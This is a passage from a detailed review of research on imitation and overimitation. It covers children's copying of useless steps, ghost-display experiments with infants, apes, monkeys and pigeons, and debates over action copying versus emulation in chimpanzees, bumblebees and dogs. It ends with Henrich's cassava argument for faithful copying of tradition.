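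The account predicts that children should copy clapping more than button pressing, because clapping is obviously not a way to open a box. March and colleagues acknowledge that children do the opposite, and suggest that their account may apply to games and rituals more than to getting things out of boxes. They also point out that a child can recognize a goal without adopting it. In a 2015 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, four-year-olds who had watched an adult perform useless actions were more likely to skip them if someone else wanted her toy out of the box.

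### How the method affects the rate

Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, argue that differences in tasks, scoring and procedure make it hard to tell why studies disagree. Scoring alone can greatly change the result. In Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment, 82 percent of the children performed at least one useless step after the first demonstration, but only 7 percent performed all four. Of the children who had seen no demonstration, 54 percent performed at least one, mostly because they liked to push the lever. Schleihauf (2020) therefore uses the term overimitation only when a demonstration makes useless actions more frequent. Marsh's experiment had no group without a demonstration, although few children would spontaneously stroke a box before opening it.

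Most scores also leave out the order of the steps, the number of repetitions and the exact form of the movement. These details matter little for testing whether children think the tap is needed, but they matter more for studying norms, since many customs, such as bowing in Japan or ritual prayer, specify how to do something, how often and in what order.

How much children copy also depends on the task. Pauen and Bach (2025), in *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children*, had 148 children take a cookie out of a transparent container, color a picture and build a tower from packs of tissues. Some of the children had first watched an adult add pointless actions, choose unlikely colors or build in a way that didn't suit the goal. In all three tasks, these children did the same things more often than children who saw no demonstration. But the amount of copying,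 and how it changed with age, varied substantially from task to task. An age trend found with one puzzle box may therefore not hold for another activity.

Marin and colleagues point out that most tasks end with a visible product or reward, whereas many rituals don't. For example, Nahua children in Mexico help prepare bread for the Day of the Dead partly to welcome the spirits of their ancestors. If children copy mainly to learn customs, tasks with prizes may measure this poorly. Prizes may also change what children attend to, particularly if nobody tells them whether they can keep the prizes.

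Some laboratory procedures probably increase copying. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children may copy every step to show that they were paying attention, much as they change an answer when an adult repeats a question. Instructions also vary: children in Marsh's study were told to be quick, while other children are told they can do the task however they want. When Pauen and a co-author varied both the place and the wording, describing the task in normative terms increased overimitation in the laboratory but not at home. Neither the wording nor the place had a reliable effect by itself.

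The demonstrator is usually an adult the child has just met. More recent studies have used parents, teachers, puppets and robots, and Bach and Pauen (2026) studied whether children aged four to seven are more likely to copy parents at home or experimenters in the laboratory. Marin and colleagues describe the findings on familiar demonstrators as mixed, because children copied familiar people more in some studies and strangers or nonhuman demonstrators more in others. Comparing parents at home with experimenters in a laboratory changes both the person and the place, so any difference is hard to attribute to either.

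### Which causes the evidence supports

By about five, children will copy a step without believing it is necessary. They copy steps they call silly, and sometimes get the reward without those steps and then go back and do them. But they copy more when a step touches the box, and older children also copy more when they can't see inside the box, so whether a step might work does seem to matter. Most likely, children readily copy anything that looks like part of operating an object, without a firm belief about what it does, and keep doing it if they think it is how the task is done.

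Wanting to be like a particular adult probably affects how much children copy more than whether they copy at all, since they also copied adults who ignored them, a woman who had torn up someone's picture, and a robot. What younger children believe is less clear. Two- and three-year-olds overimitate less, may forget steps, and are harder to interview, so beliefs about causes could still explain much of their copying.

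## Learning from objects that move without a demonstrator

In a ghost display, a puzzle box opens without anyone visibly touching it. A learner who then opens the box must have learned how from the movement of the objects or from their own exploration, because there were no bodily actions to copy.

### Building a ghost display

Researchers usually use fishing line to make an object move without a visible demonstrator. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* describes a 2018 nut-cracking test in which researchers hung a hammer on clear line outside the enclosure, raised it 50 to 80 centimeters above a nut and let it drop. A keeper steadied the hammer first and an experimenter stood beside the anvil, so the chimpanzees could see people nearby even though nobody swung the hammer. Other researchers film a demonstration and edit out the person,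 or have a computer carry out the task on its screen.

Results from a ghost display are hard to interpret without comparison groups. One group sees no demonstration, to measure how often learners find the solution by chance. Another sees a full demonstration, to test whether they can learn the task by watching at all. A third sees an idle companion, because company alone may calm an animal or make it more active.

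Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues (2008), in *Observational learning in chimpanzees and children studied through ‘ghost’ conditions*, describe a pigeon experiment by Klein and Zentall. The researchers used fishing line to move a screen that the birds could push to either side for food. Some pigeons watched it move with a passive bird present, while others had their view blocked. Pigeons that saw the screen move by itself tended to push it the same way. According to Hopper and colleagues, this was the only significant success with a nonhuman animal in a ghost condition up to that time.

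The direction matters because a moving screen attracts attention, and a pigeon drawn to it may discover on its own that the screen slides. Pushing the screen in the direction it had moved is better evidence that the pigeon learned from the movement. The result also supports Zentall's reason for separating bidirectional controls from true two-action tests, since these pigeons matched the direction even though no bird had pushed the screen.

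### Infants and edited films

Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants’ imitation of actions on objects*, tested infants of about 17 months in Taiwan with close copies of the five toys from Meltzoff's failed-attempts experiment. After finding that infants learned about as well from film as from a live adult, they edited the films. For one group they erased the demonstrator, so that a stick rose, crossed to a box and pressed a button by itself. For another they erased the stick, so that a hand moved to the box gripping nothing. Each group had 10 infants, who got 20 seconds with each toy.

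| What moved in the film | Did the demonstrated act first | Did it within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and toy | 50% | 60% |
| Toy only | 42% | 64% |
| Hands only | 14% | 30% |
| Nothing | 6% | 16% |

The ghost film worked about as well as the full one, and the film of hands alone did not work reliably better than a still picture. Infants watched all three moving films for a similar share of the time, so leaving out the person did not reduce their attention to the ghost film.

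The poor result for hands alone is harder to interpret. Infants may not understand a hand miming an action, but they might still use a real hand's movements when they can see what it holds. The results weakly suggest that they do. Infants who saw the full film tried an average of 0.3 other actions before succeeding, compared with 0.6 after the ghost film and 1.7 after the still picture. Only the full film differed reliably from the still picture, though groups of 10 are too small to reliably detect any but large differences.

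The ghost film also showed the demonstrator's hands in its opening and closing frames. Huang and Charman's next experiment partly addressed this problem with a ghost film of a failed attempt, in which the stick rose, moved toward the box and fell beside the button. The film never showed the finished result. Infants performed the intended act in 56 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent after the successful ghost film, and hardly ever copied the failed movement. They seem to have learned from the movement how the parts fit together, which is affordance learning, and had no visible person whose intention they could read.

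That weakens Meltzoff's case that infants complete failed actions by working out what the adult wanted, but the results differed for one toy, a dumbbell. None of the 10 infants pulled it apart as their first act after the failed ghost film, while half did after the successful one. The dumbbell stayed whole throughout the failed film, so nothing showed that it came apart. Meltzoff's experiment with a mechanical device also used the dumbbell, and his infants may have learned little from the device because the dumbbell's movement showed them so little. Still, infants who saw a person tug at the same toy did pull it apart, so seeing a person must have helped.

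Toddlers can also learn from a ghost display in which one object moves another. Huang and Charman describe a 2004 study by Thompson and Russell in which a toy came within reach when the cloth under it moved forward by itself. Children who saw this did as well as those who saw a person do it.

In an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, by contrast, toddlers watched a block slide into a base by itself and set off a toy airplane, but they did not then push the block to make the airplane go. They did push it if an experimenter had pushed it first, and they also did better if someone said that the block could "make it go." Perhaps the results differ because some objects suggest the action more plainly than others. A loop hanging on a prong shows how the two fit together, but nothing about a block suggests that it works an airplane.

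### Seeing only before and after

A ghost display still shows how an object moves from its starting state to the result, but some experimenters hide that movement too. In Huang, Heyes and Charman's *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, a screen hid the action from 19-month-olds. These infants matched those who had seen the full demonstration only when the researchers counted everything the infants did in their 20 seconds with each toy. Infants who had seen the full demonstration did better on the first act, so the others may have partly worked out what to do by handling the toy.

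A learner who sees only that an object has changed has to work out the action, and so can't be copying the movement of a body or of the object. But Hopper, who reviewed ghost experiments in 2010, and Whiten have suggested that a child may still infer that someone wanted to change the object.

Huang (2012), in *Outcome-Based Observational Learning in Human Infants*, tested how much the person matters. He worked the toys behind a curtain and showed two groups of 17-month-olds how the toys looked before and after. One group saw his hands, while the other saw the same states with his hands under the table. With toys made of two separate parts, such as a stick and a box, infants who saw the hands did better. Those who saw the toys alone did no better than another group shown only the result. With one-piece toys, seeing the hands did not reliably help, and only infants who saw a full demonstration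 did better than those who saw no demonstration.

The hands may have helped infants see the change as intentional, as Huang interprets the result. They also showed where to hold the objects. Seeing a stick held upright on a button comes close to being shown what to do, and 19 of 20 infants who saw that final posture then pressed the button.

Huang also used a version of the head-touch lamp, which hardly moves when someone presses it. Nine of 20 infants who saw the whole action lit the lamp with their heads or faces, compared with four of 20 who saw only the demonstrator sitting up and then resting his forehead on the glowing lamp, and none of 20 who saw no demonstration. The group that saw only the before and after states did not differ reliably from either of the others. Seeing only these states seems to be enough when the objects make the method nearly obvious, but much less so when the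 method is arbitrary.

### Harder tasks for older children

In *The Ghosts in the Computer*, Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011) tested four-year-olds on a task in which the objects gave no clue to the solution. The child had to touch three photographs on a screen in a fixed order, although their positions changed on every trial. In the ghost display, the computer showed the correct order three times by flashing a black border around each picture in turn. A child who guessed would be right on the first try about 17 percent of the time.

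| Who showed the order | After about five minutes of practice with other pictures | Without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 43–50% correct | 5–11% correct |
| Person | 57–69% correct | 65% correct |

The untrained children learned immediately from a person but learned nothing from the computer, probably because they didn't know what the flashing border meant. Children understand a finger touching a picture without explanation, but they understand that a flashing border means "touch here" only after they have used the screen. Even a person's demonstration was less useful (35 percent correct) when the border flashed around a different picture from the one she touched.

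Subiaul and colleagues had suspected that children learn from ghost displays by treating the moving object as an agent with goals. They told some of the trained children that the computer was alive and liked to be tickled, and told others that it needed power. Both groups attributed some agency to the computer when questioned afterwards, but children who attributed more did not do reliably better. The untrained children also thought of it as something like an agent, and this didn't help them. The strongest correlation between perceived agency and performance was 0.44, among the 14 children who had heard that the computer was alive, and it could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

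Difficulty also matters with physical tools. *Observational learning of tool use in children* (2010) concludes from experiments with ghost displays that children learn complex tool use through imitation, not only through emulation. Adults can also benefit from seeing a demonstrator. *Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation* describes a study by Boutin and colleagues in which adults learned sequences of arm movements. Those who had seen only the targets gained less from further practice than those who had also seen a person moving.

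### Apes and monkeys

If chimpanzees learn mainly from results, ghost displays should suit them well. Hopper and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a door that slid left or right to reveal a reward. They tested 40 chimpanzees and 40 children aged three and four, according to *Chimpanzees and children*, a University of St Andrews notice about the study. Eight of each saw the door move by itself, with no companion present, and all 16 then opened it at least once. Because a door is easy to open, the direction they slid it is better evidence of what they learned. Children tended to slide it the way it had moved. Chimpanzees showed some tendency to do the same, but less than after watching another chimpanzee. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* reports that they did so only in a version of the ghost display with a companion present.

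In a 2007 experiment, Hopper and colleagues used a harder device, from which chimpanzees could get food by lifting or poking with a tool. The chimpanzees learned from another chimpanzee that already knew how to use it, but not from a ghost display. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) count such failures as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are emulators.

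Tennie, Call and Tomasello disagree, because a ghost display removes the demonstrator's movements along with any sign of what the demonstrator wants, and often the company of another animal. The lack of company probably doesn't fully explain why animals fail to learn from these displays. In Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues' *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use*, chimpanzees watched a ghost display of tool use in a group, and none of them then solved the task. The missing goal is harder to rule out as an explanation. The chimpanzees that learned to float a peanut by watching a human pour water copied only the result, but they had seen someone produce it. Apes that learn from results may still need an agent to show them which results are worth having.

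A failure after a ghost display is also hard to attribute to the missing demonstrator if the same animals fail after a live demonstration. Great apes that saw an invisible agent push or pull a swinging door opened it themselves but didn't match the direction, whereas two-year-old children did. The apes didn't match the direction after watching another ape open the door either. Calcutt (2012), in *Capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) do not match the actions*, likewise found that capuchins matched neither a ghost display nor a live demonstrator.

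*Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* reports that none of eight monkeys opened a sliding-door box after a ghost display, compared with 14 of 21 in the main experimental groups. But the eight were alone with the box. Among control monkeys, six of 13 succeeded in groups and four of 14 in pairs, though the pairs did not do reliably better than the monkeys that saw the ghost display. Being alone may therefore explain much of the failure, although it did not stop the chimpanzees and children from opening the box.

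Some failures to learn from ghost displays may occur because what the animal sees is only weakly linked to the rewards it receives. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that macaques did learn from watching a computer make choices when those choices determined the monkeys' own rewards. However, the monkeys only had to learn which object to choose, not a new way of moving it, so observational conditioning could explain the result.

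## Whether other animals copy actions or only results

A ghost display removes the demonstrator's actions to test whether a learner needs to see them. Researchers can also keep the actions and test whether an animal copies them when another method would work as well. In the early 1990s, Michael Tomasello concluded that apes mostly don't copy them. In his view, a chimpanzee learns from a demonstrator what an object can do and then uses the object in its own way, while a child copies the demonstrator's method. If he is right, apes would struggle to pass on a dance, or a technique that no individual would think of alone.

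### Tasks that separated apes from children

In 1993, Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake and put an object out of their reach. A human demonstrator either raked with the teeth down, which let the object slip through, or turned the rake over and pulled the object in with the solid edge. The children tended to use the method they saw, while the chimpanzees raked in much the same ways whichever demonstration they watched. As a result, children who saw the teeth-down method did worse than chimpanzees who saw it.

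Call, Carpenter and Tomasello separated actions from results more fully in 2005, using a tube that opened either by breaking in the middle or by losing its end caps. Some learners saw the full demonstration, some saw only the movements on a tube that stayed shut, and some saw only the opened tube. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, while children often reproduced the movements. The chimpanzees watched a chimpanzee and the children watched a human, so the chimpanzees' failure to copy the movements can't be due to a human demonstrator.

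Tennie, Call and Tomasello's 2006 swinging-door experiment, which also included a ghost display, gave a similar result. Young children matched the demonstrated direction and great apes did not. However, most apes also opened the door without any demonstration, so they had little reason to watch how someone else did it.

This objection applies less to Clay and Tennie's 2018 experiment, because the demonstration included something the learners would not have done anyway. Before opening a small box, a human demonstrator made hand gestures that plainly had no effect on it. Children aged three to five readily copied the gestures, but none of the 46 bonobos did. The bonobos may have ignored the gestures because they were useless, or they may have been unable to copy them, since empty-handed gestures are among the hardest actions for apes to reproduce. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, by contrast,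 copied a useless step with a stick when they couldn't see that it was useless.

Two further experiments suggest that apes have trouble with the copying itself. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* (2012), Tennie, Call and Tomasello showed chimpanzees new actions without any moving apparatus to learn from, and the chimpanzees did not copy them. In *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them* (2013), Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues found that chimpanzees could tell when a person was using a movement that had worked before, so they had noticed and remembered it. But they did not use the movement on their own turn, although they were physically able to.

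### Skills an ape could reinvent

If apes rarely copy actions, something else has to explain why chimpanzee communities have different habits. Chimpanzees in parts of West Africa crack nuts with stones, for example, while most others do not, even where nuts and stones are available. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue that each ape works out such skills for itself. Their "zone of latent solutions" is the set of skills that members of a species could invent without seeing anyone perform them.

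On this view, other apes still influence what a chimpanzee learns. A young chimpanzee that sits beside a nut cracker finds nuts, a hammer and an anvil in one place, and sees that there is something to eat. This makes it much more likely to discover cracking than a chimpanzee that finds only a nut. The skill can therefore become common in one community and stay rare in another without any chimpanzee copying another's movements.

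Tennie and his coauthors explain the idea with two party games. In the telephone game, players whisper a sentence down a line, and it comes out garbled. In their variant, the players pass along only a tap on the shoulder, and a separate prompter whispers the original sentence to each player who is tapped. The sentence then survives almost intact. Someone who heard only the players' answers might think the players in the second game had copied one another more faithfully, when in fact each had heard the sentence from the prompter.

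They apply the same reasoning to nut cracking. Archaeologists have found chimpanzee nut-cracking tools about 4,300 years old that are consistent with the way chimpanzees crack nuts now. If each generation had copied the last, small copying errors should have changed the technique. But they concede that there may be only one good way to crack a nut with a stone, in which case copying and reinvention would both keep the technique the same.

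Experiments with animals that have never seen a skill provide more direct evidence. According to *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, captive chimpanzees developed a way of scooping with tools that researchers had seen in wild chimpanzees. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes a group without a demonstrator that eventually found every method of getting at some bait except unscrewing and sucking. Tennie and colleagues showed apes of four species how to make a loop from bendy material and use it as a tool, but none learned to do so.

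The main experimental evidence that other animals copy actions comes from studies that track how a technique spreads through a group. In 2005, Whiten, Horner and de Waal taught one chimpanzee to free food from a device by poking a blockage with a stick, and a chimpanzee in a second group to free it by lifting the blockage. All but two of the 32 chimpanzees in these groups then learned to get the food, and most used their own group's method. No chimpanzee in a third group, which had no trained member, got the food. If the chimpanzees in the first two groups had each worked out a method alone, each method should have been about equally common in both groups.

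Supporters of the reinvention argument reply that chimpanzees have found both methods without a demonstrator in other experiments. Seeing where the stick goes may be enough to make a chimpanzee more likely to use one method than the other. The design also does not isolate action copying, because it is a bidirectional control, in which the blockage moves differently in the two demonstrations. The experiment shows that chimpanzee groups can maintain different traditions, but not that chimpanzees copy one another's movements.

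Some chimpanzee habits are harder to explain as reinventions because they have no obvious result. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, mention chimpanzees that took up a companion's unusual posture or gait, and others that began to put grass in their ears after one group member had done it. These look like action copying, but they are field observations without controls, and it is hard to know how often a chimpanzee would put grass in its ear without seeing another do it.

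### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that needed a demonstrator

If the reinvention argument is right, apes will not learn a skill from others that they could not have worked out alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that released peanuts when a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a spring-loaded drawer, held it open, dropped the ball into a hole and let the drawer close.

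For three months, both groups had a box and about 75 balls. No chimpanzee worked the box, though many tried, and each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts inside. The boxes stayed for eight more months, and the keepers never found a ball inside one. The researchers then trained one female in each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 others learned to work the box.

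All 14 had been within 1.5 meters of a successful operation at least nine times before succeeding themselves. To test whether watching had helped, the researchers compared the order in which chimpanzees learned with the record of who had been near whom. A model without social learning fitted much worse than one that included it. Under the best model, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as a similar one that had seen none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, was close to a successful operation 406 times and never succeeded.

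The study's long first phase does not control for changes the researchers made in the second, when they fixed the box to the mesh beside the indoor enclosure, threw balls in for the chimpanzees, and handed out the food themselves. No group had this new arrangement without a trained demonstrator, so the arrangement itself might have made the box easier to use or more attractive. That wouldn't easily explain, however, why the chimpanzees that had watched more learned sooner.

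In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues studied a similar question in bumblebees. To reach sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned a lid. Only the second push brought a reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The demonstrator bees learned the sequence only when the researchers temporarily put sugar under the blue tab as well.

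Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged alongside a trained one for up to about 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although they had never been rewarded for pushing the blue tab. The bees offer a stricter test of the reinvention argument than the chimpanzees do. An earlier study found that a bumblebee forages for about eight days on average, so the 12 or 24 days without a demonstrator were longer than a typical foraging life, whereas three or even eleven months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life.

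| | Chimpanzees | Bumblebees |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a demonstrator | none of 66 in three months | none in three colonies over 12 or 24 days |
| Success with a demonstrator | 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Did learners see different actions with the same result? | no | partly, by accident |
| Could the learners have succeeded without copying movements? | yes | yes, according to the researchers |

Both experiments are good evidence that animals can learn from others what they had failed to discover alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe this as copying "know-how," or knowledge of how to produce something. But know-how need not include the demonstrator's movements. A chimpanzee could learn how the box works, including that the ball goes in the drawer, and then use its hands in its own way. That would be affordance learning or result emulation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that further studies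 must determine whether the chimpanzees copied know-how at all or learned only what to handle and where.

The bumblebee experiment came closer to comparing actions, because the demonstrators happened to use two techniques. Some pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed between the red tab and the edge of the box in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had watched a squeezer and used the same technique. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. But ten of the fifteen bees had squeezing demonstrators, so all five successes would fall in that group by chance about 8 percent of the time.

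Bridges and colleagues do not think the bees imitated. Squeezing brings the unrewarded push and the rewarded one close together, which makes them easier to associate. The untrained bees also followed close behind their demonstrators, so an observer following a squeezer was squeezing too. A bee can therefore come to make the same movement as another without translating what it sees into its own movement.

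### Selective copying in human-raised chimpanzees and in dogs

The best experimental evidence that apes copy actions comes from animals with unusual upbringings. In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* (2007), Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues gave the occupied-hands test to "enculturated" chimpanzees, meaning ones raised by people. A human demonstrator operated six devices in odd ways, such as pressing one with his forehead or sitting on it. The chimpanzees copied these actions more often when his hands were free than when they were occupied, as 14-month-olds had done with the lamp.

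This result counts against the claim that chimpanzees can't copy actions, since a chimpanzee interested only in results would use its hands whether or not the demonstrator's hands were full. It is weaker evidence that chimpanzees consider the demonstrator's reasons. A person with full hands also looks and moves differently, and these differences may explain much of the selective copying in infants.

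Dogs are useful for working out how to interpret such findings, because they have passed several of the tests designed for children, yet few researchers assume that they think about demonstrators as people do. In 2007, Range, Virányi and Huber had dogs watch another dog pull a rod with its paw, although dogs generally prefer to use the mouth. Dogs that saw the demonstrator do this with a ball in its mouth mostly used their own mouths, while those that saw it do so with an empty mouth tended to use a paw.

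In *Popperian Dogs*, a review of reasoning in dogs, Huber (2026) presents this as one sign that dogs can try out options in their heads before acting. He also cites evidence that they draw inferences. In one experiment, two people looked in the same direction while a third hid food, but only one of the two could see the hiding place. From the first trial on, dogs preferred to follow that person's pointing. Huber leaves open whether selective copying requires dogs to attribute thoughts to the demonstrator. They might weigh only the visible action, result and obstacle, as Gergely and Csibra suggest infants do.

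The finding that dogs copy selectively is uncertain. Kaminski and colleagues repeated the rod experiment in 2011 and did not find selective copying. Balls are very interesting to dogs, so dogs that saw one in the demonstrator's mouth may have paid less attention to the paw. The blanket in the infant experiments raises the same problem, and neither dog experiment resolves it.

Dogs also copy unnecessary steps. In earlier experiments, about half of the dogs touched colored dots on a wall that were irrelevant to getting food, and they did so more often when their caregiver demonstrated it than when a stranger did. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested whether dogs do this because they mistakenly think the step is needed. A caregiver stepped into a low box on all fours, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose to reveal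 a ball, and then stepped into the box again. The caregiver used these postures so that a dog could match them.

Twenty-five of the 81 dogs had first learned what each action did, by opening the bucket and stepping into the boxes with encouragement. Another 28 watched the demonstrations without this experience, and 28 controls had neither. Each dog had four one-minute turns. The researchers scored its response to the box from 0 to 4, giving 1 point for approaching it, 2 for touching it, and 3 or 4 for stepping in. The table gives the percentage of turns in which dogs did these things before and after getting the ball.

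| Dogs | Any response, before | Any response, after | Stepped in, before | Stepped in, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and demonstration | 47 | 30 | 7 | 6 |
| Demonstration only | 59 | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Neither | 36 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The experienced dogs responded to the box about as often overall as the inexperienced dogs, but later. Mackie and Huber conclude that the inexperienced dogs partly misunderstood what the box was for, while the experienced dogs got the ball first and then copied their caregiver for social reasons.

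The last two columns suggest a more cautious reading. Most of what the researchers counted as copying was walking up to the box or touching it. A dog that goes to the place where its caregiver has just been may be showing local enhancement. The control group doesn't rule this out, because those dogs saw nobody go to the box. The experienced dogs had also been coaxed into the boxes a few minutes earlier, so they may have expected approval for going back. The experiment shows that dogs respond to a demonstration even when it doesn't help them get the ball, but it provides little evidence that they copy actions.

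### Rearing, demonstrators and test conditions

The children and apes compared in these studies usually differ in more than species. The children typically live with their families, have watched people use tools every day and sit beside an adult of their own kind. The apes may be orphans or zoo animals, and often watch a human through mesh. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued in 2007 that such differences make it impossible to attribute a gap in performance to species alone.

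Rearing clearly affects how much apes copy actions. *Evaluating the influence of action- and subject-specific factors on chimpanzee action copying* describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which Tomasello and colleagues showed actions on objects to three human-raised and three mother-raised apes. The mother-raised apes copied much less. Subiaul adds that the human-raised apes outdid children on two tasks, brushing foam and wiping it up with a squeegee, which the apes may have practiced. Across all familiar actions, though, 30-month-olds were almost twice as accurate.

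Being raised by people may also explain why the bonobo Kanzi learned to make stone flakes from a demonstration. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees at a sanctuary did not learn to make and use flakes under any of six social learning conditions. But these chimpanzees were adults and some had unclear histories, so age, species and upbringing could each account for the difference from Kanzi.

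The demonstrator's species seems to matter less in some cases than one might expect, since chimpanzees failed to copy movements on the tube even when they watched another chimpanzee. The social setting may also matter. In *Chimpanzees prioritise social information over pre-existing behaviours in a group context*, Watson, Lambeth and colleagues (2018) found that chimpanzees put what others did ahead of their own habits in a group but not in pairs. Experiments that test apes one at a time may therefore underestimate how much they learn from each other in ordinary life.

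Research on other social abilities has similar problems. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, point out that apes with more experience of people understand pointing better, and that apes without this experience can quickly learn to follow pointing. They also object that researchers often treat Western children as representative of all humans. Their objection also applies to overimitation. Aka children in the Congo Basin copied useless steps less than adults did, so a bonobo that ignores useless gestures may differ less from some children than from others.

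### Whether people learn to imitate

The effect of rearing fits Heyes's broader theory that humans learn to imitate through experience rather than inheriting a special ability for it. On the account she proposed with Elizabeth Ray, people link a movement to the sight of it by watching themselves perform it.

A baby can watch its own hand move, but it needs help to see a smile while smiling. Adults help by imitating babies, and mirrors have the same effect. People also see others doing what they are doing when they clap, dance and eat together. In each case, the link between seeing an action and doing it comes from the same kind of learning that lets a rat associate a tone with food. The difference between people and apes would then lie largely in what happens to their young, since human adults spend a great deal of time copying babies, and also hold up mirrors and play copying games with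 them.

The theory predicts that suitable training could reverse the tendency to imitate. In 2007, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes had people move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Before the training, watching a finger move prepared the muscles of the same finger, but afterwards it prepared those of the other one. If evolution had fixed the link between seeing a movement and making the same one, a short training session shouldn't be able to reverse it.

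Range, Huber and Heyes found signs of a similar link in dogs in 2011. Dogs that had learned to open a sliding door with either the head or a paw watched their owner open it with the head or a hand. One group got food for using the same method as the owner, and the other for using the opposite method. The second group took longer to learn, which suggests that the dogs had to overcome a tendency to match. When all the dogs then had to match their owners, the second group made more mistakes, apparently because the earlier training had weakened that tendency.

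Newborns provide another test, since they have had little chance to learn. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that babies a few weeks old copied gestures such as sticking out the tongue. In 2016, Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that they had tested 106 babies on 11 gestures over their first weeks and found no reliable copying. Meltzoff and others reanalyzed the data and argued that the babies did copy tongue protrusion. Even if they did, one gesture would be a small part of what a two-year-old can copy.

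Subiaul argues that experience can't explain the whole gap between apes and children. Apes have eyes, hands and muscles much like ours, and some have had months of training in copying. The orangutan Chantek, which had learned signs from people, matched familiar actions directed at its own body between 67 and 100 percent of the time. But even the best-trained apes are still poor at copying new movements and gestures that involve no object. Subiaul infers that humans evolved specialized mechanisms for learning new gestures and complex tool use.

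Heyes's account is consistent with this result, because several months of training give an ape less experience than a child gets from years of copying adults and being copied by them. It also explains why apes would do best with familiar actions, for which they already have links between sight and movement. But it would need to explain how children combine familiar actions into new sequences so much more readily than apes do. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need apes that had copied and been copied as much as children are while growing up. Even the human-raised chimpanzees who passed the occupied-hands test probably had far less of this experience.

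## When faithful copying beats working out the goal

If a child or chimpanzee skips a step at a puzzle box, the worst that can happen is that the door stays shut. Some everyday procedures, however, guard against harm that people can't easily trace to its cause, so someone who works out the apparent goal and finds a quicker way to reach it may do worse than someone who copies every step. Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, bases an argument for faithful copying on such cases.

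### A step whose purpose nobody can see

Henrich's best-known example is cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that is a staple food across the tropics. Bitter varieties grow well even in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide and so deter insects. In a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make the roots safe. They scrape, grate and wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the starch and fiber stand for two more days before baking. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

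Boiling the roots alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and diarrhea that can follow a badly prepared meal, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause thyroid disease, nerve damage and paralysis after years of eating them. Henrich imagines a mother who decides the procedure is meant to remove the bitterness. She tries leaving out steps, finds a shorter method that still removes it, and has more time for her children. Years or decades later her family falls ill, and she has little reason to suspect her cooking.

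This mother emulates the goal competently but fails because the procedure has a second effect she can't see. Henrich argues that people tend to imitate healthy and successful families, so a protective procedure can spread even when nobody knows why it works. Natural selection would then favor people who trust inherited practices over their own intuitions, and he takes overimitation in the laboratory as a sign of this trust.

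Henrich thinks that understanding a practice can even spoil it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who went back to places where they had been lucky would have taught the caribou to avoid those places, whereas cracks in a bone point in more or less random directions. A hunter who saw through the ritual and used his own judgment would have become more predictable. This is a conjecture, and Henrich doesn't compare hunters who used the ritual with hunters who didn't.

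### Whether cooks need faith

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow any of the steps on trust. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and cooks can tell they work because the food stops being bitter and no longer makes people sick straight away. Only the wait before baking seems pointless, so Mercier and Morin wrote to Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research on Tukanoan cassava. She replied that the wait lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture people prefer, and that it takes time but no effort.

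If that is right, a cook who cares only about good bread will keep the step that protects her family. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like sour bread only because they grew up with it, in which case conformity could still have preserved the step. They suggest having people from other cultures taste both kinds of bread. Another test would be to offer cooks a quicker way of souring the dough. Cooks should adopt it if they wait for the taste, but not if they wait because their mothers did.

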